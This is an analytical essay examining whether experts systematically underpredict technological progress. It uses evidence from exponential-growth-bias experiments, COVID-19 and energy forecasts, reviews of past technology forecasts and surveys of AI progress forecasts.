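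Being aware of the bias does little to correct it. In Schonger and Sele's study, 83% of those given the growth rate thought most other participants had answered too low, and most of them had answered far too low themselves. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered participants help with the arithmetic for a price. The amount people would pay was hardly related to how much the help improved their answers, so they seem not to know where their errors come from.

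People can even misperceive growth that has already happened. In March 2020, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* asked participants for the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average answers formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. A person who remembers recent growth as a straight line will forecast a straight line, even if they extrapolate correctly from what they remember.

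### Experts in the first months of COVID-19

Even infectious-disease modellers, who work with compounding growth, underpredicted the early spread of COVID-19. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 41 American modellers, about 19 at a time, in thirteen consecutive weeks from February to May 2020. Early each week, the modellers forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by Sunday, less than a week later. In the first four surveys, the combined median forecast was on average 51% too low, or about half the true number.

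In the other nine surveys, the forecasts were off by only 2.5% on average. But errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, and at least one forecast was badly wrong. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports that in the survey of 16–17 March, the group's 80% range for 22 March had an upper limit of 24,180 cases, but the count was 33,404. A week later the count was 139,061, and 15 of the 18 modellers had given highest figures below that.

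The group estimated uncertainty better than its individual members did. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities, so a few very high forecasts widened the group's range. The group's 90% ranges for the end of each week included the actual number all thirteen times. A policymaker would have learned from the whole panel that a much larger outbreak was possible, but would probably have been too confident after consulting only one modeller.

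It is unclear whether the early forecasts show exponential growth bias among experts, because laboratories were rapidly increasing the number of tests. Reported cases could therefore grow faster than infections, and even a modeller who understood contagion perfectly could have predicted too few. It is also unclear why the forecasts later improved. The modellers received weekly feedback and may have learned from it, but growth also slowed in April, which made forecasting easier for everyone.

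Recchia and colleagues compared experts with the public in the British survey mentioned above. They recruited 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians through social media and 2,086 laypeople through survey firms. The median expert predicted 30,000 deaths in Britain by the end of 2020, and laypeople predicted 20,000. The official count was 75,346. The experts also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, but only 36% of their ranges for deaths contained it.

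I think this survey is weak evidence that experts misjudge exponential growth, although people often cite it for that. Britain was already in lockdown when the experts answered. The number of deaths by December depended mainly on how long restrictions lasted and how large a second wave would be, so a forecaster could calculate exponential growth perfectly and still be far off. The experts also erred in both directions. They expected the virus to kill 10 in every 1,000 people infected worldwide, about twice the estimate that Recchia and colleagues used as the answer. The survey does show that the experts were overconfident.

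*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that in March 2020 British healthcare workers also underpredicted the scale of the pandemic, though they were more accurate than other people.

Experts have also overestimated epidemics. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% of predictions were within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Of seven forecasts presented as best cases, four were still too high. A fixed tendency to underestimate compounding can't explain these overestimates. The forecasters may have compounded correctly but failed to foresee how quickly people would bring the outbreak under control.

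Comparisons with mathematical models are also evidence against a strong version of the bias. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies that compared human forecasts of influenza or COVID-19 with those of mathematical models. People tended to forecast cases better than the models in all three studies, but they forecast deaths worse than the models in the two COVID-19 studies. Deaths follow cases after a delay and in a fairly steady proportion, which gives models an advantage in forecasting deaths. If intuition about growth were the main weakness of human forecasters, they should have done worse on cases than on deaths, relative to the models.

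### Can the bias explain official forecasts?

Energy agencies forecast with computer models, which compound growth correctly if they are given the right rate. The bias could still affect the assumptions that people put into the models, but then it should leave a recognisable pattern in the results, which the solar record doesn't show.

If an industry installs 10 GW a year and that figure has been growing by 40% annually, a forecaster who ignores compounding will add 4 GW each year and expect annual installations of 50 GW in ten years. That is far below the 289 GW the trend leads to, but it is still five times the starting level. In the International Energy Agency's 2010 scenario, annual additions less than doubled over a decade, and in the later scenario that Koomey examined, they stayed level for two decades. In the experiments, only the people who added 10% a period whatever the graph showed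 predicted growth nearly this slow, and they were judging curves by eye.

The bias should also disappear in forecasts made one year ahead, because growth has not yet compounded, but the agency's one-year forecasts were low too. After renewable additions jumped by 45% to about 280 GW in 2020, it expected a similar amount in 2021, whereas extending a straight line through the 2019 and 2020 figures gives about 370 GW. Extrapolating from a single jump would have been rash, but a failure to account for compounding doesn't explain why the agency forecast no growth.

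The theory fits cost forecasts less well, because costs fall. Someone who sees a cost falling by 10% a year and neglects compounding will subtract the same amount each year and expect the product to be free after ten years. Levy and Tasoff's model therefore predicts that biased people will undervalue anything that depreciates, and their data support this. The same bias would make forecasts of solar panel costs too low, but the expert forecasts were too high.

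In the 1975 model, a β below one makes a quantity seem to fall more slowly than it does, while an α below one makes it seem to fall faster. With the values that Timmers and Wagenaar fitted, the α effect is larger for a decline like solar's. For series that started near 1,000, the median student had an α of 0.92 and a β of 0.54. If a quantity fell by 10% a year, this student would expect 50% of it to remain after five years, when the right answer is 59%. Students would therefore have been slightly too optimistic about solar costs. The experiment was small, but its results make it hard to argue that ordinary intuition about falling series produced the expert errors.

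The bias can indirectly cause high cost forecasts, because under Wright's law a forecaster who expects too little production will also expect too high a cost. This could have affected the integrated assessment models, though it would not affect an expert who simply gave an interviewer a figure for 2030.

Exponential growth bias also can't explain why BloombergNEF's forecasts for 2026 were too high. Slow updating can explain both this overprediction and the earlier underprediction.

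People who routinely plot technologies on logarithmic scales have even less reason to make the intuitive error. Exponential growth is a straight line on those scales, and Ciccione and colleagues found that people extend straight lines accurately. The sequencing specialists who met in 2002 knew that costs had followed such a line since 1990, and they thought costs could fall even faster. An analyst who sees the same line and still projects a flat future has perceived the trend correctly but decided, perhaps wrongly, that it will end.

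The bias is most likely to matter when people judge a model's output. Suppose a model with no limits on growth or costs has solar additions rising from 10 GW to 289 GW in ten years. Someone has to decide whether to believe that, and will probably rely on intuition. If the figure looks absurd, the modeller can add a cap on growth or a floor under costs until the output looks sensible. Koomey and colleagues found such limits in the models they examined, as did Way and colleagues. Modellers had technical reasons for some of the limits but little evidence about where to set them, so they may have chosen values that made the results look plausible.

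Researchers could test this by showing energy modellers the same unconstrained projection in two forms, as gigawatts per year and as doubling times, and asking how much they would restrict it. If the bias is affecting their judgment, the modellers should impose tighter limits on the gigawatt version. If they are worried about grids or subsidies, the format should make little difference.

Modellers also need readers to believe their projections. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* states that political decision makers grossly underestimate exponential growth, as laypeople do. A minister who expects solar to grow in a straight line will find a level projection cautious and a correct one far-fetched, and an agency that works for governments will hear many more complaints about the correct one. Exponential growth bias may therefore better explain why so few readers objected to the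 projections than why forecasters made them.

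## How often have experts predicted too much?

Experts have often predicted too much. In the 1970s, for example, American forecasters expected solar power to become a significant source of electricity by 2000, but it supplied almost none.

### Solar and wind in the 1970s

In *Winner, Loser, or Innocent Victim?* (1999), McVeigh, Burtraw and colleagues compared projections for five renewable technologies with what happened in the United States. They found about 60 studies from the 1970s to the 1990s and kept the 25 with enough technical detail to be useful.

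The highest projections made in the 1970s were for 45,000 MW of wind capacity in 1995. American wind farms produced about 3,200 gigawatt-hours that year. At a quarter of full output on average, 45,000 MW would have produced about 99,000 gigawatt-hours, roughly 30 times as much. For solar panels, the highest projections were for nearly 35,000 MW by 2000. The country had 89 MW in 1995. Even if that had grown tenfold by 2000, the projection would have been too high by a factor of 39.

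These were the most optimistic figures in a wide range. In 1977 the Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the electricity industry, projected almost no solar capacity even in 2020. That looked right for about thirty years but proved far too low, as the United States had tens of gigawatts by 2020. Still, even the median projection from the 1970s was far too high for wind, solar panels and solar thermal plants (which use the sun's heat), and somewhat too high for geothermal power. Only biomass did better than forecasters expected.

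For three of the five technologies, forecasters lowered their projections in each successive decade. Plotted together, the projections look like Hoekstra's chart upside down. This isn't a proper application of Nordhaus's test, because different people wrote the studies, but forecasters who were slow to accept bad news would produce the same pattern.

Cost forecasts were much better. For almost every technology, costs fell as fast as forecasters had projected or faster. The exception was solar panels, though they are now the standard example of a technology whose costs experts overestimated. A 1979 projection had the cost of building solar capacity levelling off at about $3,000 per kilowatt by 1990, but the actual cost was still about $7,000 in the late 1990s.

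Many of the forecasters assumed that mass production would bring costs down, as Wright's law implies. But costs fell on schedule without mass production in the United States. Production abroad and research may have helped, but McVeigh and colleagues did not try to separate the causes.

Renewables sold poorly mainly because conventional power became cheaper. In 1984 the US Energy Information Administration expected electricity to cost about 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour to generate in 1995, by McVeigh and colleagues' rough estimate, and over half of that was fuel. The actual cost was 3.6 cents, because oil, gas and coal had all become cheaper. Wind power cost about 5.2 cents by the late 1990s, which was less than the agency's forecast for conventional power but more than conventional power actually cost. Forecasters overestimated how well renewables would sell partly because they didn't foresee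 how much cheaper fossil fuels would become.

Some projections were too high partly because they assumed strong government support, but federal spending on renewable energy research and demonstration fell from over $1.3 billion in 1980 to $129 million in 1990. If later policy changes excuse the International Energy Agency's low solar scenarios, they also excuse some of these high projections.

Advocacy explains the errors less well. Non-governmental organisations often campaigned for renewables, but they published the lowest capacity projections for wind, geothermal and biomass, and all of those projections were too low. Projections from government studies tended to be among the highest.

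### Nuclear power and electricity demand

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 MW in 1970 to 370,000 MW in 2000, or about 17% a year. The forecast almost certainly refers to nuclear power, because 3,700 MW would have been a tiny fraction of the Community's electricity system. According to figures used by DW, the entire world had only 353,000 MW of nuclear capacity in 2017.

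In the 1970s the main error was overestimating electricity demand. McVeigh and colleagues write that forecasters often seemed to extrapolate past growth and failed to anticipate that higher energy prices would slow it. Utilities therefore committed to too many new power stations, both nuclear and fossil.

An electric utility that planned in 1975 for growth of 7% a year, roughly the post-war American rate, would have expected its sales to be 4.4 times as high by 1997. American electricity sales actually grew by 2.7% a year over that period, so by 1997 they were only 1.8 times as high.

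These forecasters were wrong because they understood compounding and trusted the trend. Their trend line was too high by a factor of 2.5, while a flat projection of the kind critics mock in solar forecasts would have been too low by a factor of only 1.8. Forecasts of nuclear plant costs were also too optimistic.

### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

Exponential growth can still fall short of forecasts. In the late 1990s, people in the telecommunications industry often said that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. *off-topic* (Lee, 2010) quotes a message from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko that links the "doubling every 100 days" claim to the telecommunications company WorldCom and its network business, UUNet. Officials repeated such figures too. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who wrote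 that in 1999 data traffic was doubling every 90 days.

Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, both researchers at AT&T Labs, had already estimated the real rate at about 100% a year in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998). That was very fast, but doubling every 100 days would mean growth by a factor of 12.5 a year. After three years, traffic would be about 2,000 times its starting level, compared with eight times at 100% a year.

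Simple arithmetic should have exposed the claim. CAIDA's *what happened instead of measurement*, a slide from an internet research group, calculates that doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic by 16 million. This was hardly possible when most people had slow modems and went online for about an hour a day. Traffic may have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995–96, but people kept quoting that rate after growth had slowed. Few could check it because public data had ended in 1995 and network operators kept their figures secret.

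Coffman and Odlyzko write in *Growth of the Internet* that the telecom crash of 2000 came when investors realised that companies had built or were building far more capacity than demand required.

This is weak evidence about experts, though, because the claim began with a company that sold network capacity, and the specialists who measured traffic got the growth rate right. It is better evidence that a forecaster who starts with the wrong growth rate can make a larger error by extrapolating an exponential trend than by extrapolating a straight line.

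### Offshore wind

In October 2025, the International Energy Agency cut its forecast for offshore wind growth to 2030 by about a quarter from the previous year's (*Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*). It attributed the cut to policy changes in key markets, supply chain bottlenecks and rising costs.

The forecast period runs to 2030, so this is a revision and not yet an outcome. But it is a change of direction for offshore wind, whose costs had earlier fallen faster than the 2014 forecasts that Gambhir examined. (The next section covers a 2022 tournament in which forecasters expected too much of two other climate technologies, green hydrogen and direct air capture.)

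### Reviews of many forecasts

Critics can find striking examples of experts predicting too much or too little, so a list of cases can't show how common each error is. A few researchers have instead scored large sets of forecasts.

The best-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?") and counted it as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower (method described in Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. Widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes were among the most accurate,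 while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the least.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but notes that they also said in the book that they were not trying to predict the future.

Their forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to the steady rise in computing capabilities and fall in costs, which were already visible in 1967. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, looked back at the same forecasts but concluded that anyone extrapolating the pace of progress in 1966 would have expected too little in electronics alone. In materials, transport and medicines, they would have expected far more than happened, as Kahn's institute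 did.

Both can be right, because Albright's scoring doesn't show when a forecast was too low. Kahn and Wiener predicted that businesses would use computers widely by 2000. That counts as a success whether computers became common in 1980 or 1999, and however powerful they became. When forecasts are scored only on whether something arrived by a given date, every miss is an overprediction.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) has the same problem. It evaluates 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if, by 2020, anyone in the world had demonstrated a fully tested system, offered one for sale or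 put one into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. It was higher for information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare (0.87), than for physical ones, such as weapons and vehicles (0.65).

The list includes a few predictions that a technology would *not* appear, and these can underestimate progress. One source predicted that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft, while another predicted that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms, so at least one had to be wrong. But nearly all the other predictions were that something would exist.

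Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count new technologies that no one on their list had predicted, so failing to foresee an important weapon did not lower a forecaster's score.

To measure the direction of error, researchers need dated forecasts and a scoring rule that penalises early arrivals as well as late ones. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so an event forecast ten years ahead could arrive up to three years early or late. They found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it.

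The funder Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used the same 30% rule and again found that errors were equally likely in either direction. The study also covered the economy, population, energy and the environment, so only some of its evidence is about technology.

| Review | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result | Can it detect underprediction? |
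|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight experts | About 45% correct | No |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% correct up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Yes, for dates |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | Available anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | Average score of 0.76 | Hardly |
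| Mullins | 423 forecasts, ten or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period | Early and late equally likely | Yes, for dates |

Much of the gap between 14% and 0.76 probably comes from the scoring rules. If someone in 2000 predicted a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as correct. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the technology came twelve years early and their rule allows six.

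Even the balanced results on timing probably understate how often forecasters predicted too much. Mullins determines the direction of an error by comparing the predicted year with the year the event happened, so an event that has never happened can't count as late. If three of ten predicted technologies arrive early, three arrive late and four never arrive, the measured errors are evenly split, but seven of the ten forecasts were too optimistic.

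But a forecaster can correctly predict when a technology will arrive and still greatly underestimate how fast it will spread. The famous errors in solar forecasts were about how much capacity the world would install long after the first panels went on sale. None of these reviews systematically measures that kind of error, so they can't rule out a general tendency to underestimate the spread of existing technologies.

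Muehlhauser, who commissioned the follow-up, found it hard to learn much from any of these exercises. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and those may differ from the rest. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether a 45% success rate reflects bad judgement or predictions they already considered unlikely. The exercises also usually lack a simple baseline, such as a trend line or a poll of educated people, to show whether the forecasts were difficult.

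Other reviews are less quantitative but also find errors in both directions. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007) reviews five decades of American forecasts. Some technologies, such as the systems that were supposed to integrate factories in the 1980s, fell short of expectations, and others greatly exceeded them.

Incentives may push forecasts up in one field and down in another. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* argues that American programme managers exaggerate what new weapons will do because they compete for money. Gambhir suspected that energy experts face the opposite pressure, because predicting very rapid progress might make them seem foolish.

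### The selection effect

People usually look for old forecasts of a technology after it has become important. This makes forecasters look too cautious even if they are unbiased.

Suppose forecasters predict how fast 100 technologies will grow over the next decade. Their forecasts average 10% a year and vary between technologies, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The forecasters are unbiased, so each technology is equally likely to grow faster or slower than predicted, and these errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points. If both follow a normal distribution, we should expect roughly the following:

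| Technologies | Average forecast | Average actual growth | Share underpredicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fastest | 16% | 22% | 95% |
| All 100 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Ten slowest | 4% | −2% | 5% |

Nine or ten of the ten fastest-growing technologies grew faster than the experts predicted. At 22% a year, a technology grows about sevenfold in a decade, compared with 4.4-fold at the forecast rate of 16%. A historian who studied only these ten would conclude that experts don't understand exponential growth, while one who studied only the ten slowest would conclude that they believe hype.

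The forecasters in this example have skill, since they give the eventual winners much higher forecasts than the losers. They underpredict the winners because a technology usually needs both good prospects and good luck to finish in the top ten, and nobody can forecast the luck. Adding 6 points to every forecast would correct the average error for the winners but make the forecasts for all 100 technologies 6 points too high on average.

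The cases of overprediction earlier in this section suffer from the same effect in reverse. Nuclear power and the telecom boom are well known because they disappointed so many people. The study by McVeigh and colleagues is less vulnerable because it covered five technologies, including biomass, which did better than expected.

Selection also weakens the argument from repeated errors, though it doesn't destroy it. An unbiased forecaster has a one-in-sixteen chance of being too low four times in a row. Among 100 technologies, about six would show such a run by luck, and people would probably remember those six. So the direction of the solar errors does not by itself show that forecasters were slow to learn.

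The size and pattern of the errors are better evidence. Selection can explain why people talk about solar rather than some other technology, but not why the International Energy Agency kept projecting little or no growth from each new level of installations. Those projections made sense only if, each year, a fall in installations was implausibly likely.

The record therefore doesn't support the claim that experts generally underpredict technological progress. Kahn and Wiener expected too much in most fields, and American forecasters of the 1970s expected far too much of wind and solar. The two reviews that counted both predicted dates that were too early and those that were too late found no bias in either direction.

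The claim that experts underpredict still holds only for technologies that later succeed. Unbiased experts would underpredict these too, so we can infer little from this about experts' judgement. It is also hard for forecasters to correct for this in advance, because they would have to know which technologies will succeed. Someone who applied the correction to nuclear power in 1967 would have raised a forecast that was already far too high.

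## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Forecasts of AI progress have been both too high and too low, but most of the large errors since 2022 have been underestimates. Forecasts made before 2020, the main subject of the claim that experts underreacted to deep-learning scaling, were more accurate than that claim suggests. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on the overall pace of progress over the next six years but wrong about which abilities would come first. They overestimated progress in game-playing programs and robots, and underestimated it in systems that write text and code.

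### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues thought such forecasts might be informative partly because long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been regular.

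Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), from the research group that ran the survey, lists the two groups' median answers separately. Levermore (2023) judged which milestones AI had publicly reached by February 2023. Some examples:

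| Milestone | First group: years until a 50% chance | Second group: chance within 10 years | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Yes |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | No |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft 2 | 5 | 70% | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | 5.5 | 55% | No |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 | 25% | No |
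| Write simple algorithms in Python | 10 | 50% | Yes |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 10 | 40% | Yes |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 10 | 30% | Yes |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 | 5% | No |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 5% | No |

Levermore counted 10 milestones reached, while the first group's forecasts implied about 9. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the same forecasts and found that six had been too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. AI had not mastered Angry Birds, though they had been 90% sure it would by then.

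Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who gives everything a 50% chance scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. More pessimism or more optimism across the board would not have helped. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner.

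A score of 0.21 isn't impressive, though. Ten of the 32 milestones happened, and someone who gave each of them a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew in 2016 that 31% was the right number, so this is not a fair rival. It does suggest that the researchers knew more about the pace of progress than about its order. (Levermore's method was slightly harsh on them, because it counted any forecast between 10% and 50% as 10%.)

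These researchers underpredicted the abilities that larger language models were about to bring, which the average alone doesn't show. Six milestones that they gave less than a 50% chance did happen, and five of those involved language or code. They gave seven other milestones a chance of between 50% and 89%, and four of those didn't happen. Three of the four involved video games and the other involved laundry.

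Scoring in 2023 also couldn't detect errors in the long-range forecasts, and the mathematical ones now look much too late. The first group's median date for the theorem milestone, which requires a system to choose its own theorems and prove them routinely, was 2066. Few people would now defend that date. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025, and contributed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, though neither achievement meets the milestone.

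### How much the wording mattered

The 2016 survey's most famous success depends on which half of the respondents you score. Alexander was amazed that the surveyed researchers had picked 2023 as the year when AI would write high-school essays, because he judged that it had happened that year. That date came from one group of respondents, while the other gave a 25% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance only by 2036. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups and published a date of 2026.

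Across the whole list, the second group's median probabilities add up to about 13 milestones by mid-2026, while a rough interpolation of the first group's answers gives about 18. That gap of five is larger than the gap between Levermore's expected and actual counts, so the survey can't show whether researchers were slightly too optimistic or slightly too pessimistic. But in a sample of ten milestones, Levermore found that the second group's forecasts were later for only five, the same for three and earlier for two.

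Forecasts of human-level AI depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance within 45 years. Other respondents first considered a few particular jobs and then said when machines would be able to do every job, and their corresponding forecast was 122 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second date should not have been later. AI Impacts reports that respondents gave a median 10% chance of the first event within 20 years and a median 0.01% chance of the second.

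Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. Those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Alexander suspects that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. If so, those answers weren't underreaction, because the respondents had no earlier forecast to revise.

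Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote careful forecasts about AI for 2017 and later scored them. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22. The forecasts were most accurate where he could extrapolate from numbers, and less accurate where he had relied on a few bullish experts or a sense that a topic was fashionable.

### Did researchers change their minds?

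Surveys since 2012 have asked similar questions about human-level AI, so we can follow the date at which researchers gave it a 50% chance:

| Survey | 50% chance by |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 |
| 2016 | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | 2060 |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2047 |

The first row comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). It uses an easier definition, under which a machine only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person, so the jump to 2061 doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic. The 2019 date comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022), which also found that researchers had come to expect several near-term milestones sooner. The last two dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).

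These dates barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though OpenAI had released its large language model GPT-3 in 2020. They then moved 13 years earlier in about fifteen months, after the chatbot ChatGPT made such models famous in late 2022. Respondents seem to have learned slowly at first and then caught up quickly.

Forecasts of narrower milestones did even worse. Alexander reports that researchers in 2022 put these milestones a median of three years later than researchers had in 2016. Many seem to have picked a comfortable distance from the present, such as "about six years", whatever the year was. Six years was often about right in 2016, but often far too long in 2022. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none arrived later. The respondents thought AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although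 a program had already beaten champions in 2019. They expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached them a few months later.

Respondents may have assumed that the tasks already finished were meant to be harder than described, but that can't explain the five ChatGPT milestones, which were still unfinished when the survey closed. A better reason for caution is that the surveys mostly reached different people. Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the change between surveys isn't the kind of revision needed for Nordhaus's test. Wording also had a large effect again. The forecast date for automating every job moved later between 2016 and 2022, to 2164, and then earlier in 2023, to 2116.

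Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, by contrast moved in both directions. According to Alexander, users moved their date for a fairly undemanding version of general AI about 20 years closer after GPT-3, then about 15 years further away for no obvious reason. In April 2022 they moved it sharply closer again, after a Google paper showed that performance was still improving with computation roughly as expected. One user defended the change by arguing that the results were predictable but still removed uncertainty. If the forecasters had only been too slow to respond to evidence of progress, they would not have reversed most of their first revision.

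### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A tournament held the same summer is a cleaner test, because the participants had a reason to be accurate and the organisers fixed the questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast a wide range of developments. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

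Both groups underpredicted AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each had assigned to the results that AI went on to achieve:

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
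| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are far from independent, since rapid progress in language models would raise all four results at once. Multiplying their probabilities, which gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, therefore understates the chance of all four happening. At the other extreme, if the Olympiad gold could only happen when the other three also happened, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold, which was 8.6%, or about 1 in 12, for the experts and 1 in 43 for the superforecasters. The experts may therefore have had one moderately unlucky miss rather than four separate failures, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters.

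AI specialists and generalists both underpredicted progress here, but the specialists' forecasts were less far off. This counts against the idea that AI researchers were unusually blind to what was happening in their own field.

The same tournament contains errors in the opposite direction. Participants expected too much of green hydrogen, which producers make with renewable electricity, and of direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere:

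| Climate outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts' forecast for air capture was too high by a factor of 60, and they were further off than the superforecasters on both questions. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. A general tendency to underestimate technology can't explain this. Neither can the selection effect that makes old solar forecasts look so bad, because nobody chose these questions after seeing the answers.

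Individual participants also did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. These comparisons cover all 38 questions with known answers, including those on topics other than AI. Many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, and simple rules do well on such questions. The result therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

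### Biological anchors

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra took scaling seriously when most researchers gave it little weight, and she still seems to have put human-level AI too late. The report is known as Bio Anchors because she used biology to guess how much computation is needed to train a human-level system. One anchor starts from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the computation that animal nervous systems performed during evolution.

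Cotra then estimated how fast developers' effective computation would grow. This depends on how much they spend, how much computation a dollar buys and how efficiently their algorithms use it. If each of these multiplies by a constant factor every year, the factors combine as

$$g_{\text{effective}} = g_{\text{spending}} \times g_{\text{hardware}} \times g_{\text{algorithms}}$$

The forecast date is the year when effective computation reaches the required amount. Averaging over the anchors gave a median of about 2052.

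Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these inputs with later data, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, and so more or less foresaw the huge investment in data centres. But she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year when it improved by about 200%. Altogether, the essay estimates that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

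Cotra's starting point was a study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 system had halved every 16 months or so, which is an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra reduced this because the researchers in that study could work directly on one narrow, well-defined task, while nobody could yet train a human-level system and measure progress towards it. We can separate the effect of the data from the effect of that judgement:

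| Assumption about algorithms | Improvement per year | Improvement after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate | 30% | 3.7-fold |
| Trend in image recognition | 68% | 13-fold |
| Later estimate for leading AI systems | 200% | 243-fold |

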